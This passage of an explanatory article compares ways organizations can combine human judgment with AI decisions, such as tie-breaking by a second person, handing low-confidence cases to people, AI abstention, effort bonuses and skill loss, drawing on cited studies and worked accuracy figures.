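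The limit also rules out the best-justified overrides. If a formula gives a 90 percent chance that someone will go to the cinema, an observer who has seen the person's broken leg can lower the estimate only to 85 percent. An organization would therefore need a separate procedure for decisive facts like this. Limited adjustment is most useful where staff would otherwise ignore the machine, and adds little if they already follow it.

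### Asking a second person to break ties

Another arrangement removes the step in which people judge the machine's advice. In *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a person and a machine each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides.

When the errors are independent, *p* is each person's reliability and *m* is the machine's, the scheme is right with probability

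*p* × *m* + *p* × (1 − *m*) × *p* + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *p*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the first person and the machine are both right in 720. The second person sides with the machine in 144 of the 180 cases where only the machine is right, and with the first person in 64 of the 80 where only the first person is right. The total is 928, or 92.8 percent, the same as for the majority vote described earlier, because this scheme also lets two people who agree outvote the machine.

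With a more accurate machine, the scheme can do worse than the machine alone:

| Machine alone | With two people who are each right 80% of the time | Ties to break, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 91.2% | 290 |
| 90% | 92.8% | 260 |
| 94% | 94.1% | 236 |
| 99% | 95.7% | 206 |

Under the log-odds weights described earlier, two independent people who are each right 80 percent of the time should outvote the machine only if it is right less than about 94 percent of the time.

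Berger and colleagues tested the scheme on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and criminal rearrest. They combined the answers of people who had worked without AI and compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice. The scheme did better in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, and needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

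They also recorded how each arrangement settled disagreements:

| | People with AI advice | Second person breaking ties |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when the AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when the AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had already given an answer tended to keep it, right or wrong. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, but also accepted the AI's wrong answers more than half the time, probably because the same cases were hard for both the person and the AI.

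The average figures suggest that the scheme did little better than the AI alone. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up about 21 percent of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up about 13 percent. The second person therefore corrected the AI in about 6 percent of all cases and wrongly rejected its answer in another 6 percent. By the same calculation, people with AI advice scored about 3.5 points below the AI. The scheme's advantage over them came mostly from avoiding bad overrides, which an organization could also avoid by following the AI.

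In the data on fake hotel reviews, an extreme example, people alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. If their errors are independent, the formula gives the scheme an accuracy of only about 70 percent, so the organization should use the AI alone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, likewise find that the scheme is most likely to beat both people and machine when the two are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If their mistakes overlap heavily and the machine is better, the scheme does worse than the machine alone.

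A more accurate second person improves the scheme. If a senior doctor who is right 90 percent of the time breaks the ties in the example, the total rises from 928 to 954, and the senior doctor sees only 260 of the 1,000 patients. But the second person should judge the case before learning who gave which answer. In the data that Berger and colleagues combined, the second person didn't know there was a tie to break. A colleague who did know might feel some loyalty to the junior doctor.

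### Handing over the cases in which the machine is unsure

The tie-breaking scheme uses at least one person for every case. People do less work if the machine decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to them. This arrangement raises accuracy if people are right more often than the machine on the cases they receive, so it works best when the machine has good metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that its confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

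*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a successful example in which people and an AI system rated the same material. Overall, the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and the people 75.1 percent. When the AI's confidence was low, it was right 60.5 percent of the time and the people 71.3 percent. Giving the people those cases produced about 11 more right answers for every 100 handed over, and the combined accuracy was higher than either alone.

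*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared several arrangements directly. Online participants judged whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was among the best models in 2024 but had no internet access in the study.

In the first stage, the researchers showed people the AI's probability for every statement and measured how often they were right at each level. When the AI gave a 50 percent chance, people were right about 62 percent of the time, so they clearly added something. When it gave more than 69 percent or less than 33 percent, people would have done better by copying it. The researchers therefore let the AI decide those statements and gave people the rest. A second stage tested the result against the alternatives:

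| Arrangement | Right answers | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest after seeing its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

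Giving people only the cases the AI was uncertain about worked better than either the AI alone or the usual practice of giving people AI advice on every case, and it took less than half as much human time as the usual practice. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases they received made almost no difference. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that even an ideal rule for combining people's stated probabilities with the AI's would have been right only 75.3 percent of the time.

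The gain was small, and it may not last as AI improves. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with web access that was right 86.4 percent of the time. The best arrangement still gave people 13.9 percent of the statements, but was only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. One likely reason is that in the original experiment, only people could search the web. Doctors who can examine a patient may keep their advantage over AI for longer.

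Handover fails if the machine is confident when it is wrong. If an organization gives people only the questions that a language model declines to answer, they will never see the ones it answered wrongly. If the model is too cautious, people, who may be less accurate, will have to answer questions that it would have got right.

### Advice only some of the time

A machine can also withhold its advice while leaving every decision to a person. This may change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. For half of the participants, roughly, an AI advised on every decision. For the others, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers had chosen at random. The researchers then compared how often people switched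 to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where everyone received advice:

| | AI always advises | AI sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The small fall among the other participants could be due to chance. Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems mainly to have prevented a decline. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice switched to the AI's answer 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later, while those whose AI sometimes abstained went from 61 to 67 percent. The experts whose AI sometimes abstained also reported less mental effort, which suggests that experts grow tired of comparing every recommendation with their own view.

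People's opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy didn't. A hospital might therefore get experienced doctors to listen more by having its system comment only when it is likely to help. But the AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, and making people more receptive to a system that is often wrong could do harm. The experiment also took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether the effect would last through months of work.

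### Paying people for effort

People may also follow or reject advice for reasons that have little to do with what they think the right answer is. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the fact that accepting a machine's answer takes less work than solving the problem. Suppose a right answer earns a reward, a wrong one costs a penalty, and solving the problem oneself has an effort cost. A person who wants the best overall result will accept the machine's answer when

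machine's chance of being right ≥ person's chance − effort cost ÷ (reward + penalty)

If a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and avoiding the effort is worth 1 penny, the last term is about 17 percentage points. A person who would be right 80 percent of the time will then accept any answer with at least a 63 percent chance of being right, even when they know they could do better, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort.

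Paying people a bonus for correctly solving a problem themselves can offset the effort it takes. Holstein and colleagues tested this on 180 people who had five minutes to identify what was in up to 30 distorted images. One group received no bonus, a second received a fixed bonus for every image they solved correctly themselves, and a third could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum total pay was the same for everyone.

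| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers on images where people usually beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Average number of images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The fixed bonus encouraged people to game the system, often by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the AI's answer, which they had just seen. The targeted bonus raised accuracy most where people had something to add, but it slowed them down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images finished gives roughly 16 right answers per person with no bonus, 17 with the fixed bonus and 15 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus is therefore better suited to work where each case matters and there is time to spare than to a long queue.

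When an organization's machine is better on average than the people who can override it, some laziness in those people is useful because it prevents bad overrides. It does harm only in cases where the person would have done better. Paying people to disagree with the machine in general would make results worse. To pay them for disagreeing only where they do better, the organization would have to know which cases those are, and then it could simply assign those cases to people.

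### The recruiters who fell asleep at the wheel

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows how a better machine could make final decisions worse by giving people less reason to make an effort. In his model, a recruiter who makes the effort to check the machine's answer is always right, but checks only when the machine's chance of error is high enough. Suppose it must be above 10 percent. If the machine has an 85 percent chance of being right in every case, the recruiter always checks and is always right. If the chance is 95 percent, the recruiter never checks and is right only 95 percent of the time.

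Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés to select people with good mathematical skills. The applications came from an international survey that had measured those skills, so there was a correct answer for each candidate. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on the résumés and followed its recommendations more readily. He reports that they were also less accurate than recruiters with a worse AI, and concludes that an organization may sometimes want a less accurate system.

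Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, works out the accuracy figures from Dell'Acqua's results and draws the opposite lesson:

| | AI alone | Recruiters with this AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The recruiters with the better AI would have gained more than 10 points by copying it, so if anything they relied on it too little. The one-point difference between the two groups is also too small to justify buying worse machines. Collins adds that the recruiters read that one system had been performing "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have affected their behavior as much as the accuracy did.

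Dell'Acqua's model depends on the assumption that people who try hard are always right. If they are right only 80 percent of the time, a machine that is right 95 percent of the time and that nobody checks is better than one that makes them try hard. His conclusion could still hold for tasks where answers can be checked easily and reliably, such as confirming that a citation exists.

### Loss of skill

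Recruiters who stop paying attention can start again the next day, but people who go years without making a judgment may lose the ability to make it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about the operators of industrial plants. Automation leaves operators to watch for rare faults, although people can't watch an uneventful display attentively for more than about half an hour. They also have to take over when something goes wrong, although they no longer get the practice they need to stay skilled.

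Bainbridge also noticed that if an organization uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the operator has no good way to tell which of the computer's decisions to reject. Preserving the operator's old skill won't solve this, since that skill was already worse than the computer's.

Newer evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which looked at colonoscopy centers in Poland. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths about 28 percent of the time before the centers introduced an AI system, and about 22 percent of the time afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the study doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall. In education, some early studies find that students learn less when they rely on AI, while others find benefits when people try to solve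 the problem themselves first.

Loss of skill can change which arrangement is best. If the accuracy of the two people in the tie-breaking scheme drops from 80 to 70 percent, and the machine is right 90 percent of the time, the scheme's accuracy falls from 92.8 to 86.8 percent. The organization would then do better to use the machine alone. The first person keeps practicing, because they judge every case before seeing the machine's answer. Handover may be worse for skill, since trainees who see only the uncertain cases never learn what ordinary ones look like.

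The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, recommends that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. It also proposes that oversight rules require people to demonstrate that they can override a system, and suggests asking whether they could still do the job alone. But that ability isn't enough, because the doctor who is right 80 percent of the time has it and still lowers accuracy by overriding a system that is right 90 percent of the time without a good way of choosing which cases to override.

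Practice has other benefits, such as preparing doctors to take over when the system is down. They can practice without putting patients at risk by recording their own diagnosis for a sample of patients, letting the system's diagnosis stand, and checking later which was right. A hospital can also insert known errors into the system's output to see whether doctors catch them, as long as it removes the errors before anyone acts on them. It should mix the errors with correct answers, because a doctor who rejects everything would catch every error.

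### How an organization could choose

No published experiment has compared all of these arrangements on professionals using a current system. An organization could make much of this comparison using one set of its own cases. It would have two people answer each case without the machine's advice, record the machine's answer and confidence, and later establish the correct answer. It could then calculate how well the machine alone, the tie-breaking scheme and various handover rules would have done. It would need a separate group only to find out what people do when they see the machine's advice.

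In the example with a 90 percent machine, a test on 1,000 cases would usually show whether the tie-breaking scheme or the machine alone is better. The two give different answers in about 100 of those cases, and the scheme is right in about 64 of the 100. Distinguishing two arrangements that differ by less than a percentage point would take far more cases, but with so small a difference the organization could choose the cheaper one.

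With Agarwal and colleagues' method, an organization that knows how often its staff are right at each level of the machine's confidence can estimate the results of many handover rules without trying them all. In their experiment, the estimates came within about 2 percentage points of the actual results. The organization could also use the same human data to estimate what a new model would do, as the researchers did for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would have to collect new data if the staff's skills had changed.

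To detect such a change, the organization would need to test its staff without the machine at the start and again after a year. It could assign some teams to tie-breaking and others to handover, then compare how much each group's unaided accuracy had fallen. An arrangement that is half a point more accurate in its first month may be a poor choice if the people it depends on get steadily worse at the work.
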